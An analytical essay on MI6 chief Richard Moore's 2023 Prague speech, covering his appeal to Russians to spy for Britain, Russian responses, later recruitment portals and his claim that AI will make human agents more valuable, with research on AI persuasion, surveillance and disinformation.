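# Richard Moore's 2023 Prague speech on AI and human spies

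## The speech and its appeal to Russians opposed to the war

On 19 July 2023 Sir Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, gave a public speech at the British Embassy in Prague. He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would change espionage but make human agents, the people who secretly help an intelligence service, more valuable. He warned that authoritarian states were using AI to spread disinformation. He also invited Russians who opposed the war in Ukraine to work with MI6.

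The government published the full text online the same day, under the title *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*. (SIS, short for Secret Intelligence Service, is MI6's official name.) After the speech, Anne McElvoy of the news outlet POLITICO questioned Moore. According to MI6's *Speech by SIS Chief Sir Richard Moore* (2023), some of her questions were about the service's duty of care to its agents.

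Moore led MI6 from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2025. He had joined the service in 1987 and had also been ambassador to Turkey. Blaise Metreweli, until then MI6's head of technology, succeeded him.

### MI6 and its agents

MI6 mainly gathers human intelligence, which is information that comes from people rather than from intercepted communications, hacking or imagery. The government sets the tasks. MI6's *What we do* explains that the service then looks for people with access to the information, asks them to share it, checks what they supply and reports it to the government in writing. The Intelligence Services Act of 1994 limits this work to national security, the country's economic well-being and the fight against serious crime.

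An intelligence officer is a member of an intelligence service's staff, trained to recruit and direct agents. Some officers work openly, others work under cover as diplomats, and a few pose as business people, students or journalists. An agent is an outsider, usually a foreign national, who secretly gives information to an intelligence officer and may have had only basic instruction. These are the British meanings. *How Spies Operate*, a guide by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, notes that Americans use "agent" for a member of the FBI or CIA and call the outsider an informant.

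Moore was inviting Russians to become agents, not MI6 staff. An official in a Moscow ministry is useful to MI6 because of the post he or she already holds, and only as long as colleagues suspect nothing. That is why Moore called the relationship between agent and intelligence officer a "unique bond of trust" and said that agents' lives depend on secrecy.

For most of MI6's history, that secrecy covered the whole service. The government did not publicly confirm that MI6 existed until 1994, and the chief, known as "C", is still its only publicly named member, according to Michigan Public's *Britain's MI6 spy agency names first female chief* (2025). No serving chief had given a public speech in the service's roughly hundred-year history until Sir John Sawers did so on 28 October 2010, according to Channel 4 News' *LIVE BLOG* (2010). Dan Lomas, in RUSI's *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), described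 the British agencies' older habit as "neither seen nor heard".

Moore wanted to loosen that habit. He gave his first public speech as chief on 30 November 2021, at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and argued that MI6 had to become more open to stay secret, because it needed technology companies as partners and a wider range of recruits. He called Prague his second, evidently not counting a 2022 appearance at a security conference in Aspen, though he quoted from it. Such speeches are still uncommon. When Metreweli spoke in Doha on 5 December 2026, The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) described it as only her second set of public remarks in the post. Because chiefs speak so rarely, foreign governments and newspapers are likely to read each speech closely.

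### The order of the speech

Moore began with Prague in 1968, then discussed "the human factor", a phrase he took from the title of Graham Greene's novel about MI6. He used it to mean the trust and judgment that work with agents depends on. Next he made his appeal to Russians. He then turned to the fighting in Ukraine and Iran's supply of drones to Russia, the Wagner group's Russian mercenaries in Africa, and China, which he said took more of MI6's resources than any other subject. After that he discussed AI, and he closed by briefly praising free societies.

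About 700 of the roughly 2,530 words in the published text (28 percent) concern AI. The appeal to Russians, including the wartime story that illustrates it, takes about 460 (18 percent). These counts involve some judgment, since the passage on AI includes several paragraphs about China's data and draft rules, but on any reasonable count Moore gave AI more room than the appeal. The two passages are also connected, because his case that AI cannot replace agents rests on the same trust he was asking Russians to place in MI6.

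In the part of the speech on Ukraine, Moore saw "little prospect of the Russian forces regaining momentum". That proved slightly too hopeful. In his farewell address, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, he conceded that the Russians were "grinding forward", though very slowly. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, put their gains for 2026 at 0.3 percent of Ukraine.

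### From the Prague Spring to the open door

The date and place of the speech were part of Moore's argument. On 18 July 1968, fifty-five years and a day before he spoke, Alexander Dubček, the leader of Communist Czechoslovakia, promised in a broadcast to complete the liberalising reforms known as the Prague Spring. Soviet tanks ended the reforms just over a month later. Moore called the tanks Russian, which made the parallel with Ukraine seem closer than it was, since the army was Soviet and troops from other Warsaw Pact countries also took part.

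Moore said that many Russians in 1968 saw that their government was doing wrong, and that the bravest of them joined Britain "as partners for freedom". He was giving his Russian listeners a precedent. In this account, a Russian who helps MI6 follows people whom history has vindicated, and is a "traitor" only in the other side's version of events.

Moore named nobody. He said in 2025 that no chief would ever confirm an agent's identity, even if the public thinks it knows who the agent is, so outsiders have to test his claim against cases that became public in other ways. The best-known case, which supports the claim, is that of Oleg Gordievsky, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who secretly worked for MI6. Galeotti writes in *Will MI6's Russian recruitment drive work?*, an article for *The Spectator*, that the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia destroyed what faith Gordievsky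 and many others still had in the Soviet system.

Mark Galeotti, a historian of Russia and its security services, thinks that agents with less noble motives probably outnumber those who act on principle. He cites the trade's acronym for why people become agents, MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. He adds that even those who do it for money like to hear that they are doing good, so Moore's language would have suited both kinds of agent. Some evidence suggests that the mix of motives has changed. Western officials told AP in 2023 that money and personal grievances used to be the main motives of Russians who passed information to the West, but that anger at Vladimir Putin's government had become a more common motive since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Those officials gave no numbers, and they work for the side that is recruiting.

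After discussing 1968, Moore turned to the Russians of 2023 who were "silently appalled" by the bombardment of Ukrainian cities and the abduction of children. To show that the official case for the war was false, he quoted Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of Wagner, who had sent his mercenaries to fight in Ukraine. In June 2023, hours before leading a mutiny towards Moscow, Prigozhin declared that the war "was needed for Shoigu to receive a hero star", referring to the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. Moore read out the statement at some length and stressed that the words were Prigozhin's, not his own.

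Citing Prigozhin was shrewd persuasion, because a Russian officer could hardly dismiss him as a British propagandist, but it is weaker as evidence, since Prigozhin was in a bitter feud with Shoigu and had every reason to blame the war on him. Moore also argued that the mutiny revealed the "inexorable decay" of Putin's rule. In *MI6 chief makes open plea to Russians to spy for UK*, Paton Walsh and Krebs report that Moore told CNN that Putin had not really fought back and had cut a "humiliating deal". Prigozhin died in a plane crash five weeks after the speech, and Putin was still in power when Moore retired.

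The invitation itself is short. Moore asked Russians who were wrestling with their consciences to "join hands with us", and said that over the previous year and a half some of their compatriots had taken that step. He added: "Our door is always open." He described the purpose as bringing the bloodshed to an end. He did not mention money. Nor did he say how to get in touch: the text contains no web address, telephone number or advice on avoiding detection. (Paton Walsh and Krebs also put the words "share secrets with MI6" in quotation marks. They do not occur in the published text and may come from the interview or from the questions afterwards.)

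A person who accepts such an invitation risks prison or death, so Moore promised that MI6 would treat offers of help with discretion and keep secrets safe, and said that "our loyalty to our agents is lifelong". He gave the example of a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who worked for MI6 in Lisbon in 1944 against the Abwehr, German military intelligence. MI6 has a picture of her photographing what looked like a top secret British document, part of a deception that fooled the German high command. Generations of MI6 officers helped to look after her in retirement. She died just after her hundredth birthday, and one of Moore's early acts as chief was to bring her ashes home. He and his colleagues scattered them in the English Channel, near where the Allied fleet had set out to liberate Europe.

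The story is well chosen because it illustrates both halves of the promise. MI6 kept her secret for almost eighty years and cared for her until she died. But MI6 picked the case, and the state she had deceived was destroyed at the end of her war, which a Russian listener could not count on. Moore also worded the promise carefully, offering secrecy and loyalty but never saying in the published text that MI6 could keep an agent physically safe. Two years later he went a little further and told Russians that MI6 would do everything in its power to protect them.

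### Why MI6 asked in public

Intelligence officers normally recruit in private. They meet a promising person, often at a diplomatic function, and spend months or years getting to know them before asking for anything. By 2023 this had become very hard inside Russia. Galeotti explains that most officers work under diplomatic cover, and that successive expulsions had closed Western missions or left them with very few staff. The Russian authorities watched the suspected officers who remained, and anyone who met one risked questioning and arrest.

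A public appeal lets disaffected officials make the first move, at a time and place they consider safe, so intelligence officers do not have to find them. Galeotti judged that the moment favoured such an appeal because disaffection inside the Russian state, and even inside its security services, was higher than it had been for decades. William Burns, then director of the CIA, had called it a "once in a generation" chance to recruit. Galeotti also suspected that Moore enjoyed provoking the Kremlin.

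The CIA had appealed to Russians before Moore did. In 2022 it posted instructions in Russian for contacting it through the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software that hides their identity and location. On 15 May 2023 it opened a channel on Telegram, the messaging service on which many Russians get their news, and its first post was a video (CIA, 2023). In the two-minute film, titled "Why I made contact with the CIA: My decision", actors play Russian officers who secretly contact the agency through its portal. At the end, a narrator says that his family will live with dignity because of what he did. An official told CBS News (*CIA seeks to recruit Russian spies with new video campaign*) that the agency wanted people from many backgrounds, including science, finance and cyber technology, and that the campaign had nothing to do with regime change.

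Moore and the CIA both appealed to Russians' conscience and pride in their country. The CIA also showed viewers how to make contact, in Russian and on a service they already used. Moore spoke in English to diplomats and officials in an embassy, and did not explain how to make contact.

### Moscow's replies

Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, answered on Telegram the same day. She wrote that people might believe Moore about open doors and secrets "if you showed us the Skripals", and that the British usually ended up destroying those who trusted them. Sergei Skripal was a Russian military intelligence officer who had secretly worked for Britain. Russia convicted him of treason, then released him in a 2010 prisoner exchange, and he settled in England. In March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia fell gravely ill in Salisbury from the nerve agent Novichok. Britain accused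 Russian intelligence of trying to kill him, which Russia denies.

Her reply could deter Russians from spying for Britain even if it convinced no one of Russia's innocence. Those who accept the British account would conclude that Moscow can reach a former agent in a quiet English town years after letting him go, while those who accept Zakharova's would conclude that Britain disposes of the people who help it. Galeotti considered the attack on Skripal, together with the 2006 killing of the defector Alexander Litvinenko in London, probably the biggest obstacle to recruitment, and ECCLESIASTIC's long retirement does little to remove it.

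Two days later the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, responded. According to TASS's *Russian Intelligence Service slams MI6 chief for asking Russians to spy*, the SVR claimed, without offering evidence, that the "Anglo-Saxons" had a long tradition of eliminating traitors once they had no more use for them. The rest of the statement was mocking. It praised the British officers who had fought Nazism beside the Russians, compared Moore unfavourably with James Bond's boss, and recalled how effectively the Cambridge Five, Britons who included a senior MI6 officer, had spied for Moscow. TASS wrongly counts George Blake, another MI6 officer who worked for the KGB, among the five. The jibe about the Cambridge Five was the part of the statement most relevant to Moore's promise, because an agent's secret is safe with MI6 only if nobody inside MI6 is passing it on.

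The Russian media at first scarcely mentioned the speech, according to Galeotti. Life News, which is thought to be close to the security service FSB, reported only the comments on China. In September 2023, Maria Butina devoted an hour of state television to Moore. Butina had spent more than a year in an American prison after admitting that she had tried to infiltrate conservative political groups for Russia. She opened the programme with a translated clip of Moore's appeal to Russians and asked whether he seriously expected them to fall for such "cheap recruiting methods".

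In December Moore thanked Butina's channel on social media. He wrote that MI6 had been puzzling over how to reach its audience in Russia, and "we never thought Russian state TV would step in to help". Butina told AP that anyone who watched the whole programme would have seen an ugly portrait of him and would never want to work for Britain. She may be right about most of her viewers, but MI6 was not trying to reach most of them. A single official with access to secrets who heard the clip and ignored the commentary would have justified Moore's thanks. Nobody outside MI6 can say whether there was such an official.

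### Results and later channels

There are no public figures on how many Russians responded to Moore's speech. His remark that others had already come forward covers the eighteen months before he spoke, so it isn't evidence of the speech's effect. A CIA official told CBS News that the agency would not have stepped up its own campaign if the earlier efforts "had not yielded results", but declined to say how many Russians had responded. In October 2024 the CIA called the Russian campaign a success and extended it to China, Iran and North Korea, according to Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025). The agency presumably thinks the method is worth the cost, but a video costs very little and one well-placed agent would justify many of them, so the expansion doesn't show that many Russians responded.

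On 19 September 2025, in his last speech as chief, Moore recalled and renewed his Prague appeal and announced Silent Courier, a dark web portal through which people can send messages to MI6. The Prague speech had offered no such channel. Speaking in Istanbul, he said that many of the service's best agents had been volunteers, which is the nearest he came to arguing publicly that open invitations work. The government's press release, *New dark web portal launched to recruit spies to support UK security*, acknowledged that the portal built on the CIA's approach. The portal is open to anyone in the world with sensitive information about terrorism or hostile intelligence activity, not only Russians.

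The procedure leaves much of the work to the volunteer. According to Martin's *MI6 launches darkweb portal to recruit foreign spies*, MI6 posted instructions on YouTube in seven languages, including Russian. It tells would-be agents to find a device and an internet connection that nobody can link to them, download the Tor browser, which conceals a user's location, and only then open the site. MI6 also recommends a trustworthy virtual private network, which hides the sites a person visits from the local internet provider.

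Volunteers can make a mistake at any of those steps, and the Russian authorities stand to gain if they do. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that when the CIA opened its Telegram channel, Zakharova called it "a very convenient resource for tracking applicants". The security company Silent Push has since uncovered fake websites that imitated those of the CIA, two groups of Russians fighting on Ukraine's side, and a Ukrainian hotline for Russian soldiers. The company believes that Russian intelligence, or someone with the same aims, probably ran the sites to identify Russians who opposed the war. Tor can hide volunteers from their internet provider, but it can't protect them if they enter their name and workplace on a fake site.

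## Why Moore thought AI would make human agents more valuable

In the Prague speech, Moore said some people had asked whether AI would put services like his out of business. He answered that "the opposite is likely to be true". He did not separate his reasons, but they amount to four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Moore first argued that AI would make information "infinitely more accessible", so the secrets it could not reach would be more valuable. In his fishing metaphor, AI would trawl the ocean of open-source information, which anyone can lawfully obtain, while MI6 would catch the remaining secrets "with a well-cast fly". He also argued that the spread of disinformation and fakery would make verified reporting more valuable. He added that, besides collecting information, agents can take direction from MI6, "identify new questions we didn't know to ask", and sometimes influence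 decisions inside a government or a terrorist group. Finally, he claimed that one person's willingness to confide in another would remain human however far AI advanced.

Moore expected the frontiers of machine capability to advance "with startling speed". He also thought it possible that digital tools would come to "understand – or rather, to be able to predict" human behaviour better than people can, a large concession from the head of a service that depends on judging people. He corrected himself mid-sentence to concede only prediction. Software might predict that an official will agree to help MI6 without understanding what the decision means to that official.

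Moore's predecessor, Alex Younger, made the same argument in 2018, before chatbots made it topical. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, he told students at St Andrews that even in an era of AI, human intelligence would "become even more important in a more complex world". Chiefs of a service that runs agents have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their reasons can be tested independently of that interest.

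### Secrets that AI cannot reach

Plentiful open information can make a secret worthless. If software can work out from satellite pictures, customs records and job advertisements where a country builds its missiles, an agent who knows the address has little to offer. So Moore's claim depends on how many important secrets leave no trace in open material.

The usual argument for human agents is that intentions leave the fewest traces. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, argues that technology is good at monitoring what adversaries do, but only human sources can reliably reveal what they intend. Leaders of authoritarian states and terrorist groups often settle the most sensitive matters face to face, away from networked devices.

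Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, makes a different argument in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026). He expects AI to make high-quality technical collection cheap and widely available. If every state can afford it, it won't give any of them much of an edge over the others, but a well-placed agent will. This seems to me the stronger version of Moore's claim, because it holds even if AI keeps getting better at finding things out.

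"Only human sources" is too strong, because hackers and interceptors also reach secrets, including intentions that people write down or discuss near a phone. Moore knew this. He credited the verified reporting he wanted to "human agents and technical operations" together, so that sentence supports the case for secret services in general and only partly the case for agents. The services have also been investing in hacking. Younger said in 2018 that cyber was MI6's fastest-growing directorate. In 2026 the CIA made offensive cyber operations a core mission, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The best defense of Moore's view is that hackers often need agents. Some networks have no connection to the internet, as SCSP points out, so somebody inside has to let the hackers in.

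Moore said that human intelligence would "increasingly be defined as those things that machines cannot do". It is fairer to read this as predicting a division of labour than to take it literally. He named particular things that would stay on the human side, such as influence inside a government and the willingness to confide, and he could be wrong about any of them. Taken literally, the statement could not be refuted, because even if AI took over nine tenths of the work, the remaining tenth would be human intelligence and therefore indispensable by definition.

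### Agents who use AI to invent intelligence

AI-made disinformation makes a trustworthy report more useful, but it also makes it harder to know which reports to trust, including those from agents. Mulligan describes how an agent who has lost his access, or wants more money, could give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his ministry and his own past reports, and get back plausible new intelligence. If he ran the model on his own computer, he would not have to send any of this over the internet. Someone who never had access could invent a whole career. In the past, a fabricator with convincing forged photographs or documents usually had an intelligence service behind him. Mulligan suspects that some agents already use AI in this way, though he names no case.

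Unlike the reader of an anonymous document, an intelligence officer has time with the source. The officer can compare years of reports with what later happened, ask questions the agent could not have prepared for, and check the answers against intercepted communications. Moore's claim therefore holds up well for agents whom MI6 has tested over a long period, but it is weaker for a stranger who has just made contact through a portal such as Silent Courier.

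AI may also help with the checking. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even 98 percent accuracy would cause problems, because most agents presumably tell the truth. Suppose a service has 1,000 agents, 20 of them fabricators, and the system is right 98 percent of the time about both groups. It would flag nearly all the fabricators, but also about 20 honest agents. Half the agents it flagged would therefore be honest, and any false accusation could end a relationship that took years to build.

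### A decision that nobody wrote down

A hypothetical case shows what agents can add. Four ministers meet to decide whether to sell artillery shells to Russia. They leave their phones outside and write nothing down. A senior official who attended is uneasy about what they agreed.

AI could do much of the work of recruiting her and checking her account. It could use staff directories, travel records and old speeches to estimate who attended, and identify her as someone with access and perhaps doubts. It could draft an approach in her language, suggest quiet places to meet, and later compare her account with shipping data. But it could not look up what the ministers agreed, because no record exists. It might infer the answer once trains full of shells began to move, but by then it might be too late to stop the sale.

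The official could also mention that one minister had objected, which nobody at MI6 had thought to ask about. MI6 could then ask her to find out whether he was likely to resign, and she could argue for delay at the next meeting. A hidden microphone might have caught the ministers' words, but it could not have done either of these things. ECCLESIASTIC, the wartime agent in Moore's story, likewise did more than report. She helped to mislead the German high command. But an agent who argues for a policy draws attention to herself, and she may become a less impartial witness to the debate.

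The official is irreplaceable because she was in the room, but that does not mean the person who recruits her has to be human. Moore's points about scarce secrets, verified reporting and what agents can do concern people with access. His point about confiding is about their bond with an intelligence officer. Even if AI took over much of the officer's work, MI6 would need agents as much as ever. Some of that work looks hard to hand over, such as deciding whether the information justifies the risk to her life and answering for that decision if she is arrested. It is less clear whether she needs a human to confide in.

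### Whether AI could win an agent's confidence

SCSP has described how software might recruit agents. Its report, which draws on workshops with former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry, opens with a fictional scenario set in 2028. A system called MARA detects that a researcher at a foreign ministry has been anonymously posting doubts about the ethics of national research policy. With an officer's permission, it starts a conversation with the researcher on a technical message board under a false identity. After about a week, the researcher offers a secure way to talk, and the officer takes over and arranges a meeting, posing as a corporate recruiter. SCSP thinks AI could manage hundreds of such conversations at once, but wants a human to make the final decision to recruit.

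The report is inconsistent about trust. It quotes Moore's remark about the "extraordinary bond" with approval and says no algorithm can build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country. Yet its summary credits AI with holding long conversations that "build rapport and trust" and with delivering the recruitment pitch. These claims are consistent only if the trust that AI builds is enough to start a relationship but not to sustain one.

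There is now good evidence that AI can persuade strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers raised it by about 7.

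Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. An official who would confide only in a human might confide in an AI that posed as one, so the preference Moore relied on would not necessarily keep intelligence officers employed.

Recruiting an agent is still a very different task. These participants had signed up for paid surveys and stood to lose at most a pound, while an official who helps MI6 risks prison or death. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, not whether they would reveal a secret. AI's advantage also seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied, which may well matter less to a wavering official than reassurance. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation.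 When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, that figure fell to about 12 and it lost its lead over debaters who had had extra coaching.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An agent has to stay persuaded for years. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders were all strangers, and that AI might not outdo someone the listener already knows and trusts. An intelligence officer has usually spent months getting to know a potential agent and earning their trust before asking for secrets.

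Better imitation could help Moore's case. If AI can pass for a sympathetic human online, a careful official has more reason to distrust any message and insist on meeting in person. On this view, the bond between agent and handler survives because frightened people want to see whom they are trusting, whether or not they could have confided in software. This depends on their being able to meet safely.

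### Meeting agents under AI surveillance

In Prague, Moore did not discuss how AI might affect those meetings. Younger had been more candid in 2018, when he spoke of a "potentially existential challenge" to a secret service's traditional methods.

According to Mulligan, following a well-trained intelligence officer used to take several teams, vehicles and a great deal of waiting, so only the most capable states could do it regularly. Cameras can now watch suspected officers' homes and the main stations. Facial recognition can identify the people an officer passes in the street, and AI can flag each encounter as a possible handover and put the other person under watch. Because the recordings are kept, a security service that becomes suspicious of an official in May can look up whom he passed in March.

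Prediction could also help hostile services. Moore said it might one day outdo human judgement, but did not say whose tools would make the predictions. SCSP expects hostile services to analyse their own security-cleared staff and find the vulnerable ones before Western services do. Mulligan points out that software designed to forecast crime could also forecast where officers will meet their agents. Such forecasts would produce many false alarms, since very few officials ever become agents, but an authoritarian state may not mind questioning innocent people.

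Mulligan nevertheless thinks surveillance has limits. He notes that people in every city drop paper cups every day, and occasionally one contains a memory card that an officer has left for an agent. No security service can examine every cup, but it can examine every one dropped by a known intelligence officer, so he expects officers without diplomatic cover to become more important. He would let officers use AI to plan their routes but leave the final choice to idiosyncratic human judgement, because the other side may be running the same software.

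None of this directly contradicts Moore's thesis, since an agent in the Kremlin may be worth more because surveillance makes the next one harder to recruit. But it makes the thesis less comforting than he presented it, because MI6 could be right that agents are becoming more valuable and still end up with fewer of them.

### How MI6 and the CIA use AI

Moore described two ways MI6 was already using AI. His teams used it to "augment – but not replace" their own judgement about how people might act. They also combined their skills with AI and bulk data (large datasets mostly about people of no intelligence interest) to find and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia for use in Ukraine.

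The work on weapons is the only concrete operation Moore mentioned, and he gave it one sentence. He did not say what data MI6 used, which shipments it had found or how many it had stopped. The use is plausible because arms deals leave traces in shipping, trade and company records, but outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. The example also does little to support the claim that AI would make human agents more valuable, because it is equally consistent with AI doing work for which MI6 once needed agents.

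Moore's successor, Metreweli (2025), likewise promised in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* to use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills". She asked more of her staff than Moore had, saying they would become "as fluent in Python", a programming language, as in other languages. Her main theme was human agency, people's capacity to choose, and she thought MI6 mattered most when it listened. She recalled terrorists who explained how to defuse a bomb and smugglers who revealed where to find dangerous material. An agent of several decades' standing told her that British values were the reason for taking such risks. These stories support Moore's account of why people confide, but most presumably date from before any AI could have held such conversations, so they cannot show that AI would have failed.

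In Doha a year later, Metreweli again described her profession as resting on trust "between human beings who share and keep confidences". She also called MI6 an early adopter of AI and urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Moore seems not to have changed his mind either. Four months after leaving office, he still described MI6 as a human intelligence organisation at its core, built on trust, while stressing the "astonishing pace" of technological change, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence* (2026).

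The CIA's leaders sound more impatient. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that "we have to be aggressive". SC Media reports that Ratcliffe has reorganised the offices that buy and run the agency's technology, with AI among the priorities.

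That speed makes it harder to keep the promise that AI will augment human judgement and not replace it. In The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation recalls that as the agency's tools grew more powerful, it became more tempting to treat their output as authoritative. The most effective systems, in this account, pushed users to challenge assumptions and understand the context before they acted. An intelligence officer who routinely accepts the software's assessment of an agent has let it replace his judgement, even if the policy is only to augment it.

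## Hostile states, disinformation and the race to master AI

In the Prague speech, Moore argued that authoritarian regimes hid their intentions in "a blizzard of propaganda and disinformation" and were increasingly using AI to do it. He predicted that ministers would ask MI6 more and more often to find out how hostile states were using AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways". He also said that MI6 and its allies intended "to win the race to master the ethical and safe use of AI".

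In a speech on 30 November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Moore warned that Britain's adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, according to DW's *UK spy chief* (2021). He said they did so because they knew it would give them leverage. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* also covered the speech. By 2023 he had moved from describing investment to describing use. He also discussed AI's impact on intelligence work with Anne McElvoy in Prague, in an interview released as POLITICO's *MI6 chief Richard Moore on Ukraine and the future of intelligence gathering*.

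### AI propaganda and its audience

Moore did not name any disinformation operation, but at least one was already public. In February 2023 the research company Graphika reported that a pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage had used AI-generated newsreaders to present videos for an invented outlet, Wolf News. So Moore was right that such propaganda had begun, though none of the videos Graphika found had more than 300 views.

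Later operations were more ambitious. In a June 2025 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI described a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and then replies to them, so that each post seemed to have started a discussion. The operators also used it to draft performance reviews of their own work. Another network, probably Russian, produced German-language posts about the 2025 federal election for a Telegram channel with under 2,000 subscribers and an X account with about 27,000 followers. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told the American broadcaster NPR that AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement. OpenAI can see only the operations that use its products, so it would miss a government running a downloaded model on its own computers.

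AI's clearest benefit to propagandists so far is saving labour. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a Russian-backed website that in September 2023 began using AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-argued champion debaters, suggest that this material could change minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another study, in which conversations with AI before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements do. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of similar effects outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology. This lack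 of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that better explains the gap. The experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

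Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, or 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions in a group vary). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because in ordinary life people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

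A hostile state might try to slant a popular chatbot, which would resemble the secret condition. On this evidence, doing so would have little effect on any one user. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close referendum, but only if the slanted chatbot reached most of the voters.

The experiment is less relevant to fakery, which was closer to Moore's concern. He said AI was "blurring the distinction between fantasy and reality". A forged recording can do damage without persuading people of an argument. It may need to fool them for only a few hours, and if forgeries become common enough, people may stop believing genuine recordings too. Measuring opinions on an economic policy would not detect this damage.

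In Doha on 5 December 2026, Metreweli said that Russia was dramatically increasing its misinformation budget and its use of AI for "personalised manipulation". Her example was a "completely fake" story that week about a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Straits Times reports no figure for the budget or for the story's reach, and Russia denies waging hybrid warfare. A bigger budget would show that Moscow expects propaganda to work, which is some evidence that it does, though governments also spend money on things that don't work.

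### The data trap

Moore gave China as his example of a more lasting danger. He said a government that hands its citizens' data to another state risks a "data trap" that will "dilute your sovereignty and leave you vulnerable". He had used the term "data trap", alongside the more familiar "debt trap", in a BBC interview on the day of his 2021 speech.

A government that lets another state copy its data can't undo that the way it can repay a debt. Even if the buyer of a Chinese health or transport system knows what the supplier wants with the records today, it can't know what Chinese analysts could learn from them in ten years by using better software and combining them with other datasets. Health records, for instance, could help an intelligence service find an official with an expensive illness in the family. MI6 is well placed to understand the danger because it searches bulk data itself.

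As evidence, Moore said that China, when it sold Covid vaccines, "often ensured" that buyers would have to share their vaccination datasets with Beijing. He named no buyer and cited no contract, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened or what the datasets contained. Israel also shared data in return for early doses, under a January 2021 agreement to supply Pfizer with data on the results of its vaccination campaign. That agreement covered aggregate data that did not identify patients, and the recipient was a company studying its own product. Moore's alarm was justified if China's contracts gave the state records of named individuals, but if they gave manufacturers anonymous totals, they were much closer to normal practice. His wording fits either case, although "Beijing" suggests the first.

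### China's data and China's models

Moore also thought that data would help China develop AI. He said that AI "in its current form" needed colossal volumes of data, and that a country with more data could train its systems faster. China had huge datasets at home, had been "hoovering up others abroad", and had little concern for personal privacy. He called this an advantage that Britain could never match, or would never wish to.

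China's large quantity of data and disregard for privacy have not given it the best models, but it is close. The strongest Chinese models are open-weight: their developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that such models generally trail the best closed American ones by a narrowing margin. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The same month Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, described GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as rapidly closing the gap.

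This doesn't refute Moore, because AI progress depends on more than data. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China might be further behind without its data. But Moore didn't distinguish between kinds of data. Developers train language models largely on public text and computer code. American companies have had plenty of both, and vaccination records would add little. Personal data matters far more for surveillance. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese facial recognition companies developed more commercial software after receiving government contracts that gave them access to more surveillance data. Moore's argument therefore applies best to the surveillance systems that threaten MI6's meetings with its agents, and rather poorly to chatbots.

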